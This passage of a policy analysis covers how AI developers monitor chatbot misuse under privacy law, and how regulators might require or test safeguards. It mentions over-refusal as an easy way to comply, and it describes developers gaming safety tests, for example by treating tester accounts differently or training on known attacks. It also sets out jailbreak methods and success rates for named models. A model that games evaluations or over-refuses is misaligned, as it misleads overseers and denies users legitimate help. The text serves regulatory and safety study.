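European law also covers voluntary monitoring. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever a developer processes personal data about people in the EU through a service offered there. Chatbot conversations contain a lot of such data, so the developer needs a legal basis for monitoring them. Google relies on the "legitimate interests" that it, its users and the public have in detecting abuse, which it must weigh against users' rights. The regulation also requires companies to collect no more data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it. It sets stricter conditions for data on health, politics, sexuality and criminal offences. Its limits on automated decisions might also apply to a fully automated ban, at least if losing the account seriously affects the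 person.

None of this prohibits monitoring. A developer can defend keeping logs for 30 days by pointing to attacks that unfold over weeks, but it would have more trouble defending a two-year log of every conversation that a weak classifier flagged.

The EU's ban on general monitoring, by contrast, binds governments. Article 8 of the Digital Services Act bars authorities from imposing a general duty on intermediary services to monitor what they transmit or store, or to actively look for signs of illegal activity. Intermediaries include internet providers and companies that host users' material. A chatbot doesn't fit this category well because it writes the answers itself. Storing users' prompts looks more like hosting, as do shared links and public custom chatbots. Until courts settle the question, a developer cannot count on Article 8 to protect its whole service.

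The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights is a second barrier, which does not depend on that classification. It protects privacy and personal data against legislators too. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's highest court struck down a directive that made telecoms companies store records of everybody's calls and emails, even though it did not cover what people had said. A law requiring developers to keep the full text of every chat would interfere more deeply with those rights.

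### Summaries and clusters in place of chats

If a developer does monitor, it can still reduce how much its staff see. Anthropic built Clio to find out how people use Claude without having employees read their conversations. Tamkin and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Clio*. It has four steps:

1. A language model reads each conversation and notes features such as the topic and the language. Its instructions are to leave out identifying details.
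2. Another model turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings lie close together. An algorithm called k-means then groups them.
3. A language model reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and description, again without private details.
4. The system sorts the groups into broader categories that an analyst can browse.

K-means chooses the groups so as to make this sum as small as possible:

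- Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ₍ᵢ₎‖²

Here xᵢ is the list of numbers for conversation i, and μ₍ᵢ₎ is the average of the lists in its group. The sum is small when every conversation lies close to the centre of its group. Clio then discards groups with too few separate users, and a final model checks the descriptions for private information.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 synthetic conversations whose topics they already knew. It recovered the true distribution of topics with 94% accuracy, against 5% for random guessing. This shows that Clio describes common uses well, at least in synthetic conversations, but the test gives little evidence of how well Clio detects a use that occurs once in a million chats.

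Clio also revealed misuse by a network of automated accounts, which used similar prompts to write spam for search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but the conversations stood out as a group, and Anthropic removed the accounts.

Somebody had to trace the group back to its members to remove them, so the privacy of the summaries depends on who may take that step. Clio hides lone users most thoroughly because it discards small groups. This protects a person with a rare disease, but it would also conceal the only person asking about a particular pathogen. Clio is therefore a good tool for detecting spam and influence campaigns but a poor one for detecting weapons-related misuse.

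### Scores without text, and short retention

A developer can also score each conversation as it happens, delete the text and store only the score. Breaches and court orders then reveal much less. But neither investigators nor users who want to appeal can see why the system gave a high score.

Scores can still reveal some patterns over time. If they are independent, each one changes the odds that an account is misusing the model:

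- new odds = old odds × Πᵢ [P(sᵢ | misuse) ÷ P(sᵢ | harmless)]

In this formula, sᵢ is the score of conversation i, and Πᵢ multiplies the ratios together. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work. Suppose such an attacker is three times as likely as a harmless user to receive a middling score. Five of these scores multiply the odds that the user is an attacker by 3⁵, or 243, without the developer storing any text from the conversations.

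The method fails when each part of a project is innocent on its own, like the login page, email program and hosting instructions in a phishing kit. Web developers ask for the same things and get the same scores, so each ratio is 1 and their product is also 1, however many scores the AI developer keeps. Only the combination of requests reveals the misuse, and the scores do not record it.

A developer could store a little more, such as the checklist of attack components in Isak and Dressman's Magnet system. An investigator would see "login page, email program" but not whose login page it was, a detail that might clear the user.

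A provider can keep all chats for a month and flagged chats for longer. Investigators can then look back and notice something they did not expect. But a patient attacker can take longer than the retention period. If someone spreads a project evenly over 60 days, a 30-day log never contains more than half of it, unless an early part was flagged.

### Logs that the customer holds

Anthropic and OpenAI now propose to leave the log with the business customer and use software to search it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) introduced Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI began rolling out to API customers on 22 September. Anthropic planned to phase in Enterprise Frontier Safeguards from the autumn.

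*What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a summary of OpenAI's technical guide by the consultancy Convective, describes OpenAI's version. When a classifier flags an exchange or a sampling rule selects one, the system encrypts it and stores it in the customer's own cloud storage for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index but no copy. If the software finds a problem, OpenAI learns only the category and severity of the alert. The customer can investigate using its own records and choose what to show OpenAI.

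Anthropic describes software that analyses a rolling window of a customer's traffic for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials. Alerts go to the customer's own staff. Banks and law firms wanted this because their rules limit who may see privileged or confidential material. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer must now find people to review the alerts.

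Both schemes still keep some record. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia says that no system can detect behaviour across time without retaining some information. According to Gogia, before Anthropic announced its new scheme, it wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted to keep the alert and leave the details of the case with the customer.

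A court could still order the customer to produce the log. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* says neither company has addressed whether a litigant could obtain the log by suing the developer. It also warns that "our employees can't see it" differs from "our systems can't see it". A program has to decrypt the text to search it, and the customer has to trust that the program does nothing else.

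### Processing in sealed hardware

Sealed hardware, usually called confidential computing, is meant to replace some of that trust with a technical check. The processor encrypts its working memory so even the people who run the machine cannot read it. Before sending anything, the customer's computer requests an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware that identifies the exact software running on it. If the customer accepts that software version, the customer releases the decryption key. The software then reads the conversations inside the sealed part of the machine and sends out only an alert.

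An alert with 20 possible categories and five levels of severity can take 100 values, so it reveals fewer than seven bits of information (log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6). That is very little if the customer agreed to the categories, but a category such as "criticises the government" would fit into the same seven bits. Customers therefore need to know what the software checks for. Publishing the classifier in full would help attackers practise against it, so a sensible compromise would be to let independent auditors inspect it and to have the hardware confirm that the inspected version is the one in use.

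Apple's Private Cloud Compute has used a similar design for AI requests from Apple devices since 2024. It shows that sealed processing can work at scale, but not that it can support an investigation, because the system deletes each request after answering it. Sealed processing can also be breached. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD machines with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the server, which most thieves lack but the company that owns the building has.

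The engineer Sai Deep Tetali leads work on such infrastructure at OpenAI. In a talk in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali presents it as a way to support strong safeguards without routine human access, but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. An update changes the software's fingerprint, so customers have to approve it again, but developers sometimes need to change a classifier within days of a new attack. Appeals are difficult because nobody at the developer can read the disputed text.

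### A case that needs linked history

OpenAI says Private Safety Processing can find patterns across related interactions while preserving zero data retention. The phishing kit is a fair test of such claims. Suppose one person obtains its three parts in separate sessions within a month, first through one company's account, and then through two companies' accounts with stolen keys.

| What the system keeps | One company's account | Two companies' accounts |
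|---|---|---|
| Clusters of summaries | Misses it, unless many accounts do the same | Misses it, unless many accounts do the same |
| Scores only | Misses it | Misses it |
| Full 30-day log held by the developer | Can find it | Can find it if something links the accounts |
| Full 30-day log held by each customer | Can find it | Misses it, unless the developer can combine the logs |
| Flagged and sampled exchanges held by each customer | Can find it if all the parts were kept | Misses it, unless the developer can combine the logs |
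| Full logs from both customers in sealed hardware | Can find it | Can find it if something links the accounts |

A system that keeps every exchange would keep all three requests. If it instead samples one exchange in ten (an invented figure) and none of the three looks suspicious, the chance that it keeps all of them is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. A more sensitive classifier would refer more such requests, but would also put more harmless text into the customer's storage.

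So the claim holds in one important case, where the company is honest and the misuse comes from an employee or a stolen key. The company's full log contains the pattern, software can find it, and the company has every reason to act on the alert, so the developer's staff never need to read anything. This covers many of the banks and hospitals that objected to Anthropic's rule.

It holds much less well when the customer is the suspect. The platform that gave life scientists in unsupported countries access to Claude had chosen zero data retention to hide its users' prompts. If alerts went to the customer, the platform's operators would have received the warnings about themselves. OpenAI's version would at least give the developer the category and severity, which is enough to close an account. But in the worked example, 38% of the conversations still in the queue after two automated checks were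 harmless. A developer that cannot read the conversations must either act on the alerts and punish many innocent customers, or ask the suspect for an explanation.

Pooling many customers' logs in sealed hardware would handle the stolen keys better, and it is the only option in the table that links accounts without showing the text to the developer's staff. Neither company has announced such a pool. Competing banks would have to let the same software read all their records, and a flaw in that software would expose all the records together. Someone would still have to read the login page and the email program to confirm that they belonged to a fraudster.

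For now, a developer that gives up access to the logs must choose its customers more carefully, which favours large, established companies. Consumers, who have the least power to negotiate, cannot apply for zero data retention, Private Safety Processing or Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, so they have the least protection from having their conversations read.

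## Whether regulators should prescribe methods or require outcomes

Developers mostly decide for themselves how long to keep a conversation, what to block and which users to report to the police. A government that wants to influence these decisions can require particular methods, such as keeping every log for 30 days. Or it can require a result, such as a model that criminals can hardly use, and let each developer decide how to achieve it.

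### Specific or vague, means or ends

People often describe this as a choice between rules and principles, but that merges two questions. One is how specific a requirement is. The other is whether it names something the developer must do or something it must achieve. All four combinations are possible:

| | Names an action | Names a result |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | Keep logs for 30 days | Resist 99% of the attacks in a standard test |
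| Vague | Monitor users appropriately | Keep the risk of misuse acceptably low |

Outcome requirements can be specific. The one in the top right cell lets the developer choose its methods but still gives an inspector a number to check.

Writers on AI regulation often treat outcome-based regulation as a form of principles-based regulation. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) uses "outcomes-based" and "principles-based" as two names for the same approach. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) groups outcome-based and management-based regulation under principles, though it notes that some scholars see real differences. It gives crash testing of cars as an example of regulation by principle. But US crash standards set the impact speed and limit how far a dummy's chest may compress, so they are very specific requirements about results.

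The US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* distinguishes means from ends, and also "micro" from "macro" regulation. A micro requirement targets one cause of a problem, such as a faulty valve, while a macro requirement focuses the company on the whole problem, such as explosions at the plant.

### One duty in four forms

A *method requirement* obliges a developer to use a named practice. An *outcome requirement* obliges it to achieve a stated result but lets it choose how. Under a *management requirement*, the developer must write, follow and review its own plan for controlling a risk. Under a *disclosure requirement*, it must publish or report its practices, but the law does not prescribe them.

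Suppose a legislature wants to stop people from using frontier models to break into computer networks. It could write the duty in any of these forms:

| Form | What the developer must do | What an inspector checks | How a developer could comply and still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Screen all prompts and answers with a classifier, keep flagged exchanges for 30 days, and have a person review them within 24 hours | Software, logs and review times | Run a poor classifier and skim the flagged text |
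| Outcome | Withstand 100 hours of attacks by an approved outside team, and still answer 99% of a set of legitimate security questions | Test results | Pass, then fall to an attack the team did not try |
| Management | Assess how people could use the model to attack networks, write a plan to prevent it, test the plan and revise it every six months | The plan, and whether staff follow it | Write a long plan that changes very little |
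| Disclosure | Publish its monitoring practices, bans and successful appeals every six months | Whether the report is complete and true | Publish accurate figures that show it does almost nothing |

The National Academies class the management form as a requirement about means because it tells companies how to manage themselves, even though it feels flexible. The classification of disclosure depends on whether its purpose is to inform customers or to make the company notice and address its own part in the problem. Canada's Bill C-34 would use the disclosure form for police referrals.

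A legislature could also make developers pay for the harm their models help cause, without setting any duty in advance. This is also an outcome requirement, and the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting would have a similar effect if they succeed. The National Academies warn against relying on liability alone where the harm could be catastrophic. Companies may underestimate their liability because they do not expect an accident, and a bankrupt company cannot pay for the damage.

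### The argument for setting objectives

Schuett and colleagues discuss monitoring and preventing misuse, one of the nine practices on the UK government's 2023 list. They think requirements for this practice should be "quite abstract" because the best techniques keep changing. In their view, standards bodies should not tell developers which practices to use, but could set objectives, such as a certain level of robustness to jailbreaks.

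That example is more specific than the paper's general advice, which is to begin with principles such as reducing risks "to an acceptable level". A required level of robustness is a measurable outcome. Schuett and colleagues distinguish between legislation, regulations and voluntary standards, and the higher sources of law tend to be more abstract. A statute could therefore require robustness in general terms, while a standard, which is easier to revise, specifies the level.

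They propose that regulators oversee how developers meet these objectives. Regulators would need investigative powers and perhaps staff permanently based in the developers' offices. Before releasing a model, a developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Independent evaluators would check its claims. As good practices emerge and regulators gain expertise, the regime should move towards rules.

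A law that prescribes a method can become outdated as techniques change. If a legislature in 2025 had required developers to run separate classifiers on prompts and answers, it would have locked in a design that attackers had learned to exploit and that Anthropic soon replaced with Constitutional Classifiers++, which uses less compute.

The recommendations rest on seven assumptions, which the events of 2025 and 2026 have treated unevenly.

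1. *Risks are poorly understood and change quickly.* This still holds, at least for cyberattacks, where part of an international expert review from February 2026 was out of date by the autumn.
2. *Many safety practices are new and unproven.* This is less true than it was. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported on the first trends report from the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, found weak safeguards at some developers that could be fixed with published methods already in use elsewhere. Monitoring across a whole conversation is less mature, as the Oxford benchmark showed.
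3. *Developers are best placed to invent safety practices.* They are for safeguards that depend on a model's activations or on real traffic. Outsiders have been more useful for finding faults, as Amazon's researchers were with Fable 5.
4. *Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.* *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a footnote in Anthropic's safety framework that let the company consider lowering its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. Anthropic reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small, and promised to press the US government for regulation. Its partial retreat on 30-day data retention, after customers objected, also suggests that caution is expensive for a company that acts alone. This is a good argument for a common requirement of some kind.
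5. *Regulators lack expertise and information.* The gap in expertise has narrowed, at least in Britain. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes two years of government-led tests of leading models. The information gap remains, because the developers or their customers hold the logs.
6. *Regulators are better at judging companies' practices than at writing detailed rules.* The evidence is thin. When the US government restricted Fable 5 over a bypass that Anthropic considered minor, the two sides had no agreed scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Judging a practice is hard without one.
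7. *Developers can cope with legal uncertainty.* Schuett and colleagues had in mind a handful of companies worth billions, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These can still cope, but users may pay for the uncertainty. A developer that does not know what a regulator will accept has a reason to block more than necessary.

The second assumption is important to the argument and has weakened most. Schuett and colleagues accept that more detailed rules might be preferable once adequate safety measures exist and policymakers can describe them. They also show that regulation can move in the other direction. US nuclear regulators began with detailed rules but shifted towards principles from the 1990s, because the rules had been burdensome and had not prevented major accidents such as Three Mile Island.

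### Requiring developers to plan

Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails* for management requirements instead. Fixed rules suit a fairly stable group of products with known problems, but AI products vary too much and change too fast. General-purpose models are especially hard to cover with a uniform performance test because people use them for so many things. Coglianese and Crum would have each company list its system's uses and possible harms, plan how to control those harms, check the results and correct the plan. Outside auditors and regulators could inspect the records.

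They cite encouraging results from other industries. Toxic pollution fell in US states that required factories to plan how to prevent it, and foodborne illness fell after regulators made food companies analyse their own hazards. They also accept some narrow prescriptions. For example, a law might require a chatbot to give a crisis hotline number to someone who asks how to harm themselves.

Their case is strongest for AI in general, with examples ranging from self-driving cars to film recommendations. Misuse of frontier models is a narrower subject, and a common test is more practical for it because a fairly small number of developers sell similar products and face many of the same attackers. But the argument applies well to investigations across accounts, because a fraudulent dating service and a foreign influence campaign leave very different traces and no single test would cover both.

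Under a management requirement, a company can follow its plan faithfully without becoming any safer. The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) points out that such rules do not require companies to show that the risk of a major incident has fallen. The National Academies add that regulators may lack the expertise to review each company's plan, and that small companies may have to hire people to write one.

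### The argument for prescribing methods

A duty to keep misuse "acceptably low" is hard for developers to interpret and for regulators to enforce in court. After a disaster, the developer can say that its safeguards were reasonable at the time, and the regulator must prove otherwise with evidence that is mostly in the developer's hands. If the law prescribes a method, the regulator only has to show that the developer didn't follow the required method.

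*A Comprehensive Review and Systematic Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Regulation Policies* (2023) warned that leaving methods to companies "may lead to catastrophic results", because AI lacked accepted benchmarks by which a regulator could judge performance. Researchers have since built tests of resistance to jailbreaks, so the objection is somewhat weaker for that kind of safeguard. It still applies to most other monitoring, where there is no accepted measure of, for example, how well a developer finds influence campaigns or decides whom to report.

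Vague duties also favour large firms. OpenAI can pay lawyers to interpret a principle and several teams of testers to show that it has complied, while a newcomer might find a checklist cheaper. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, their advice to the US standards agency NIST, Schuett, Williams and colleagues suggest lighter duties for developers of less capable models. This helps most newcomers, but not one whose model is as dangerous as those of the leading firms. A checklist can also favour large firms if they persuade the regulator to base it on what they already do.

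Prescribing methods also lets regulators protect users' privacy. A law can set both minimum and maximum retention periods for conversations and specify who may read them. A developer held responsible only for preventing misuse has an incentive to collect more text and keep it longer.

Some practices are settled enough for regulators to prescribe now, and the simplest is a contact point for the police. OpenAI promised direct contacts with Canadian police only after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, although any developer could easily have arranged them earlier. Technical advances are unlikely to make such a contact obsolete.

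Incident reporting is nearly as simple, since a law can state which events must be reported, what the report must contain and how soon the regulator must receive it. Schuett and colleagues agree that regulators can already specify the kinds of information developers should report about their models.

Log retention is only partly settled. A 30-day minimum for ordinary API traffic would be close to what the large developers already do. But a law passed in early 2026 that required developers to hold the logs themselves would have ruled out the systems Anthropic and OpenAI announced later that year, in which the customer holds them. A legislature would do better to specify how long logs must be kept and leave open where they are kept. It would also have to respect the constitutional limits on compulsory monitoring.

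### What banks' monitoring shows

Banks have monitored their customers for decades under laws that mix these forms of regulation. US law prescribes some methods exactly, such as reporting cash transactions above $10,000 and keeping most required records for five years. Banks must also use their judgement to identify suspicious activity, which they must normally report within 30 days of detecting it.

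Judgement becomes distorted when the law punishes only one kind of mistake. Let p be the probability that a customer is laundering money, F the fine for failing to report a launderer, and c the cost of filing a report. If the authorities always discover such a failure, a bank that wants to save money will file whenever

- p × F > c, or p > c ÷ F

Suppose a developer had a similar duty to report dangerous users, with a $10 million fine for failing to report one and a cost of $1,000 per report. It would report anyone with more than a 0.01% chance of being dangerous. In the worked example of police referrals, a report did more good than harm only above about 0.5%, a threshold 50 times higher. To raise the developer's threshold to that level, the legislature would have to cut the fine to $200,000 or charge for needless reports. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), which analysed this problem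 for banks, the economist Előd Takáts concluded that excessive fines can leave investigators with more reports but less information, and suggested lower fines and a fee for each report.

The figures are consistent with this. US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 fiscal year. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, surveyed 19 institutions that had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports in 2017. At the institutions that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up from law enforcement. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in 2017 that authorities further investigated only about a tenth of European reports.

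Banks have an interest in making the reporting system look wasteful, and follow-up rates understate its value because investigators also search old reports. The US Government Accountability Office estimated in 2020 that more than 70% of the staff it surveyed at six federal law enforcement agencies had used banks' reports. Even so, most reports are about people whom nobody later investigates. A needless report about a chatbot user could reveal far more about that person than a list of payments would.

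Regulators responded by moving towards a "risk-based" approach. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) notes that the label covers quite different practices across industries. In banking it is largely a management requirement, under which each bank assesses where its own risks lie and directs its checks there. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, made the approach the foundation of its recommendations in 2012. In October 2025, US regulators told banks they do not have to document each decision not to file a report.

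Letting firms choose their own methods has also caused problems. TD Bank had a monitoring programme, but between 2018 and 2024 it did not automatically monitor 92% of its transaction volume. It pleaded guilty in the United States in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Other banks reduced their risk by dropping whole groups of customers. In 2013 Barclays moved to close the accounts of many money-transfer firms, including one that Somalis abroad relied on to support their families. An AI developer with similar freedom might refuse all customers from certain countries, or all independent biologists, because that is cheaper than identifying the dangerous ones.

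### When the outcome is too rare to count

Ideally, a regulator would measure how much harm people do with a model. This might be possible for common crimes such as fraud, but not for catastrophes. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* explains that regulation against rare disasters is inherently hard to assess, because so few would happen even without it.

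If the chance of a catastrophe is r each year, and the years are independent, the chance of seeing none in n years is (1 − r)ⁿ. Ten years without a catastrophe are therefore compatible with quite a high risk, since there would be a 5% chance of this even if r were 26%. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 1% a year, a regulator would need almost 300 years without a catastrophe, with the same models and the same attackers throughout.

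Regulators therefore have to measure proxies for the harm, such as what the model can do. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes choosing a capability level at which misuse could occur and matching it to a score on a set of test tasks. If the model scores lower, the developer can argue that it needs no safeguards against that misuse. Schuett, Williams and colleagues likewise advised NIST not to make a model's release depend on whether its estimated risk is below a maximum acceptable level. They preferred capability thresholds with corresponding safeguards.

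Once a model is capable enough to be dangerous, the useful proxy is how well its safeguards resist attack.

### How to test safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for a developer, which are easiest to follow with the example of network attacks:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve. The developer turns a ban in its usage policy into a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying out such attacks with the model. It also names the attackers it has in mind, such as novices working alone.
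2. List the safeguards. Some stop a person who has access from getting harmful help, as classifiers do. Others, such as identity checks, keep dangerous people out. A third group, which could include a bounty for new jailbreaks, keeps the rest working over time.
3. Collect evidence that they work. The developer can pay people to attack the system, run fixed sets of harmful requests or automate the attacks. Outsiders should gather the evidence or at least assess it.
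4. Plan to test again, since people will discover new jailbreaks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan for retesting are sufficient, and write down why. The Institute recommends showing the reasoning to outside reviewers and perhaps publishing an edited version.

These steps come from the AI Security Institute's research paper *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, which is accompanied by a template of questions for developers. Neither document sets a pass mark. A law that made the steps compulsory as they stand would impose a management requirement.

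To turn test results into a pass mark, someone has to connect them to actual harm. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents one way to do so, which *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) works out in detail for an imaginary developer. Testers with at least the resources of a novice attacker try to get harmful requests answered, and the developer records how much effort this takes. A mathematical model then estimates how many real attackers such an obstacle would deter. A much simplified version is

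- expected attacks per year = N × q(t) × s

N is the number of people who try to misuse the model in a year, t is the number of hours they need to get past the safeguards, q(t) is the share who persist that long, and s is the chance that someone who gets past the safeguards carries out an attack. Suppose that 1,000 people try, the safeguards hold for 30 hours, 2% persist and 1% of those carry out an attack. Multiplying N, q(t) and s gives 0.2 attacks a year, or one every five years. If the safeguards held for only three hours and 30% of people persisted, there would be three attacks a year. All these figures are invented, and the real ones would be hard to find. Testers can measure t, but they learn almost nothing about N, q or s, so the estimate of harm is much less certain than the measurement of t.

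Comparisons between models avoid some of this uncertainty. In July 2026 Timm and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation FAR.AI, combined known jailbreak techniques into 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided attacks. They tested these on four leading models, with requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. They called an attack universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five subject areas.

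| Model | Universal attacks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 guided by experts | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Such a test is very good at exposing weak safeguards. A regulator who learns that anyone can find a reliable jailbreak for $58 can tell that the safeguards are weak without modelling how persistent attackers are. On this basis, Timm and colleagues propose a minimum standard that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of these kinds should reliably get dangerous help. This is an outcome requirement, although their report also recommends methods for meeting it, such as monitoring the model's reasoning and internal signals.

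A pass proves much less. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%. Timm and colleagues count more than 100 million possible combinations, so if their sample was representative, up to 300,000 might work. The test also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, and these adaptive attacks are often more powerful. Timm and colleagues say that meeting their standard does not guarantee a secure model.

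A test result can also go out of date or fail to apply elsewhere. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists newly discovered ways around safeguards as an outside development that can change what users get from a model. The US digital rights group CDT (2024) warned that measurements of a model's safeguards may not hold for the apps that other businesses build on it. A business might add tools or instructions that the testers never saw.

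### How developers could game a fixed test

Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen as an example of a company exploiting rules. Its diesel cars contained software that recognised an official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during the test. But an emissions limit sets a required outcome and leaves the engineering to the carmaker, so the scandal is at least as much a warning about requiring specific outcomes as about prescribing specific methods.

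An AI developer could do something similar by applying stricter safeguards to accounts it knows belong to testers. It could also train the model or its classifiers on the test's known attacks, which would raise the score without protecting much against new ones. Or it could block every question about computer security. The model would then pass easily but be useless to defenders, so the outcome duty in the worked example also requires answers to legitimate questions.

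A developer may also improve its score by retaking a test until it gets lucky. Suppose an unsafe system has a 10% chance of passing on any one attempt. If the developer can retake the test freely and report only its best result, the system has a better than even chance of passing within seven attempts (1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 52%). Regulators should therefore ask for the result of every attempt.

Even an honest developer can improve its results on a narrow test without making its models safer overall. Timm and colleagues found ten expert-guided universal attacks in biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, they found as many or more on Grok 4.5. A regulator that tested only biology would have seen only the improvement.

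The obvious defence against manipulation is to keep the test secret. According to techUK (2024), a British technology trade association, the UK institute keeps the details of its methods confidential for this reason, and does not intend its evaluations to certify systems as safe or unsafe. Secrecy is harder to justify if a company can lose the right to sell its model because of a test that it cannot examine or challenge. Schools handle this by publishing the syllabus but not the exam questions. A regulator could likewise announce the subjects, the kinds of attacker and the pass mark, but change the attacks every time. It should run some of them through ordinary accounts, so that the developer cannot tell which users are testers.

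### Matching the form to the task

No single form suits all of monitoring. The National Academies note that regulators tend to combine management requirements with narrower ones aimed at particular sources of risk. For misuse, a reasonable division would be:

| Part of monitoring | Most suitable form | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Contact point for the police | Method | Cheap, easy to check and unlikely to go out of date |
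| Reporting serious incidents to a regulator | Method | The regulator needs prompt and comparable reports |
| Keeping logs | Method, with a minimum and a maximum period | Investigators need history, and users need a limit |
| Blocking help with weapons and serious cyberattacks | Outcome | Techniques change quickly, but outsiders can test the result |
| Finding misuse across accounts | Management | Cases differ too much for a single test |
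| Deciding which users to report to the police | Management and disclosure | Fines for missed attackers would encourage needless reports |
| Bans and appeals | Disclosure, with a method requirement for appeals | Outsiders need totals, and banned users need a deadline |

The outcome requirement for blocking should come with a measure of wrongful refusals, because otherwise the easiest way to comply is to refuse scientists and security researchers. The requirement should also apply only to severe harms, because testers can agree fairly well on whether an answer would help someone build a weapon but would struggle to agree on whether a political leaflet is deceptive.

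Police referral is the hardest case. A numerical target makes no sense because a good developer might refer many users one year and very few the next. A fixed list of warning signs would miss people like the Tumbler Ridge shooter, whom OpenAI's old criteria did not cover. A management requirement could instead oblige the developer to write down its criteria, train its reviewers, ask the police which reports were useful, and review old cases when the criteria change.

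The division should change as tests improve. Regulators could move monitoring across accounts from a management requirement to an outcome requirement once researchers have a benchmark that reflects real traffic and allows far fewer false alarms than the Oxford benchmark.

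## What frontier AI laws require and how compliance is checked

Most frontier AI laws passed so far require developers to write a plan for severe risks, follow it and report certain failures, but leave the design of classifiers, logs and penalties to the developers. They cover only some of the harms that usage policies forbid.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that they could harm public health, safety or fundamental rights on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations).

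Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, requires developers of these models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", including those that come from people's use of the model. Developers must also attack their own models to find weaknesses, protect them from theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". These are mainly requirements to manage risk, because the article doesn't specify any safeguards against misuse or set an acceptable level of risk.

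The duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission, acting through its AI Office, can now demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and order the developer to reduce a risk. It can also fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €30 billion would be €900 million, about 11 days' turnover.

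### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is too general for developers to work from on its own. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a Code of Practice from July 2025, describes one way to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Code a voluntary tool and its safety chapter a minimum standard of practice. A developer that doesn't follow the Code must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which means persuading the Commission that its own approach is good enough. Meta chose not to sign the Code when it came out.

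Signatories to the Code decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, justify the decision, and release a model only if it meets their criteria. Their safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking. This outcome requirement is vague because the Code sets no threshold for sufficient robustness.

The Code's examples of safeguards include most of the methods that developers already use: filtering training data, screening prompts and answers, training the model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users. None is compulsory, but signatories are expected in many cases to adopt "at least the state of the art", so a large developer would find it hard to justify leaving out a method that its competitors use successfully. This standard rises as techniques improve, but developers and regulators can disagree about what the state of the art is.

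The Code contains less on detecting misuse after release. Signatories must monitor their models to learn whether the risks are still acceptable, and must consider a list of possible methods. Two of these resemble the work of a misuse team, namely "privacy-preserving logging and metadata analysis" and collecting information about breaches of the model's usage rules. The others include user feedback, rewards for reporting faults, and searches of public forums and known malware. A developer could rely mainly on these other methods and learn something about the risks without checking whether suspicious accounts are connected.

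A developer that runs its own products on the model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, must also monitor the model in those products. The Code does not clearly extend this duty to apps that other businesses build. It sets no minimum period for keeping ordinary chats, but signatories must keep their records of serious incidents for at least five years.

Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. It must also consider whether its model creates other risks, and the Code gives sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images as examples. A big influence campaign could fall under manipulation, but a romance scam with a few hundred victims probably would not.

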